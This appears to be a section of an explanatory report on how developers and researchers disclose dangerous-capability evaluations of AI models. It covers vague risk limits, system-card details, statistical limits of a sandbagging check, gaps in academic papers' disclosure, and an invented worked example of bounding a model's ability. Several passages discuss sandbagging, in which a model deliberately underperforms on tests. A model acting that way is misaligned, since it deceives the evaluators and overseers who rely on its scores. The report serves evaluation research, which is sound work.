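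The frameworks were especially vague about how much risk a company would accept. Every company scored below 25% on this, and many used words such as "severe" without a measurable definition. Even if an excellent evaluation shows that a model solves at most 7% of a set of dangerous tasks, nobody can say whether that upper bound is acceptable unless the company has set a limit. Stelling and colleagues scored the companies' written commitments, so a company's actual practice may be better or worse than its score suggests.

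### What system cards and papers disclose

Developers usually report their tests in a system card, a document published with a model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists what one Anthropic system card reports about its biological tests, including the agent software, the use of helpful-only versions and extended reasoning, comparisons with people, and the scores that would rule a danger in or out. These details are more useful than a score alone because they let a reader judge which kinds of underperformance the developer tried to prevent.

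In June, Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, replacing "a 1M token limit" in one section with "an unlimited token budget". A reader of the original could reasonably have blamed some failures on the limit, but the correction rules out that explanation.

The card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a check for sandbagging and refusals that had a model grade a random sample of 1,000 records from dangerous-capability tests. The blogger Zvi quotes this passage in *Claude Opus 4.6* and reports that Anthropic thinks the model would be unlikely to sandbag without ever mentioning it in its written reasoning. Zvi argues that developers shouldn't count on this being true of future models.

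The sample size also limits what such a check can find. If 1,000 random records contain no sign of sandbagging, the evaluator can be 95% confident that it occurs visibly in fewer than about 0.3% of all records. But if one important test makes up only 0.1% of the records, the sample will contain about one record from it. Sampling each test separately would be better for finding sandbagging that is limited to a few tasks.

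Carro and colleagues criticise recent system cards from the largest developers for saying little about why they include particular tests or whether the developers ran others they didn't report. They recommend that evaluators register their plans before they begin and explain any later changes, as researchers do in medical trials. Registration could be particularly helpful for upper bounds, because a developer that wants to show its model is safe benefits from a low score and so has a reason to stop searching early. If it has to state the prompts, the budget and the stopping rule in advance, an outsider can check whether it stopped early.

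Academic papers often disclose even less. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026, revised in September) is an audit that identified 18,574 papers testing language models in fields such as medicine, law, education and coding, and obtained the full text of about a quarter of them. The table shows how many of the papers it obtained in full disclosed each detail, counting only papers to which the detail applied.

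| Detail | Papers that disclosed it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning mode was on | 21.2% |
| Date of the test | 18.4% |
| Use of tools | 5.6% |
| All applicable settings | 1.2% |

Even when a paper describes its prompting strategy, readers may not be able to repeat the test. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an earlier audit of 159 medical papers in leading journals, which found that only 49.1% gave the exact prompt.

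About half the abstracts nevertheless drew conclusions about AI in general instead of the model the researchers had tested. That model was usually behind the best one available. To measure the gap, Gringras and Salahshoor used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks and gives GPT-5 a score of 150. The median gap was 10.45 points, but for most papers they had to assume the test took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers with a usable test date and a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points.

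Several small weaknesses in a test can combine to produce a much lower score. If nine settings each reduce performance by a tenth, and their effects are independent, the score falls to 0.9^9, or about 39%, of its original value. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that nine successive downgrades would reduce a score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, from 80.8% to 9.9%. This is only a rough illustration, because six of the nine steps are estimates and the other three also involve a change of model.

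The audit is itself limited because a language model extracted the information from the papers, and Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the original tests. Some of the failures in those papers might persist with the best current model and a thorough search, but a reader can't tell which ones without the missing details.

### A worked claim

Suppose a developer has promised to add safeguards before releasing any model that can solve 15% of a certain kind of task. In each task, an agent gets an unfamiliar program with one planted fault and has to find an input that makes the program crash. In this made-up example, the evaluator's report might contain the following details.

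| Item | Details |
|---|---|
| Model | Model M, helpful-only version of 1 September 2026 |
| Users covered | Teams of up to three people who spend up to two weeks, know the published methods and can't fine-tune the model |
| Evaluators | Six specialists, who spent four weeks |
| Prompt set | Twelve starting prompts, printed in full, including a plain request and a request for step-by-step reasoning |
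| Search method | GEPA on 60 development tasks, then a rewritten prompt after each failure on a test task |
| Attempts | Up to 30 per test task, each from a fresh start |
| Token budget | 50 million per attempt |
| Verifier | Software that runs the program on the agent's input, and a person who checks every success for cheating |
| Held-out result | 2 of 120 test tasks solved |
| Second team | 4 of the same 120 tasks solved, using its own prompts and the same limits |
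| Fine-tuning check | 3 of the 120 tasks solved after training on solutions to the development tasks |
| Expiry date | 31 March 2027 |

The evaluator should base the upper bound on the second team's result, the best one. That team solved four of the 120 test tasks, or 3.3%. If the test tasks are a random sample of tasks of this kind, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the same search would solve no more than about 7.5% of them. One success in 30 test tasks would also be 3.3%, but the upper limit would be about 15%, which would leave no safety margin.

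The second team solved twice as many tasks as the first, so the evaluator might allow for one more doubling. Eight successes out of 120 would give an upper limit of about 12%, which is still below 15%. The report should state that allowing for one doubling is a judgement. The fine-tuning check makes a hidden ability less likely, but it can't rule out that the model performs well in training and sandbags only on the test tasks.

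The full search could take each team 3,600 attempts, which would cost about $36,000 at the average of about $10 that AISI reported for attempts at this token limit. The evaluator could check each month whether the claim is going out of date by trying new prompting methods and agent software on the 60 development tasks, which would cost much less. The claim should end early if one of these methods solves many more of the development tasks, if the developer changes the model, or if users gain the ability to fine-tune it.

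With these details, the evaluator can claim that, until 31 March 2027, a team of the kind described would get this version of Model M to solve fewer than 15% of such tasks. If such a team got it to solve 30 of 120 new tasks before then, the claim would almost certainly be false.
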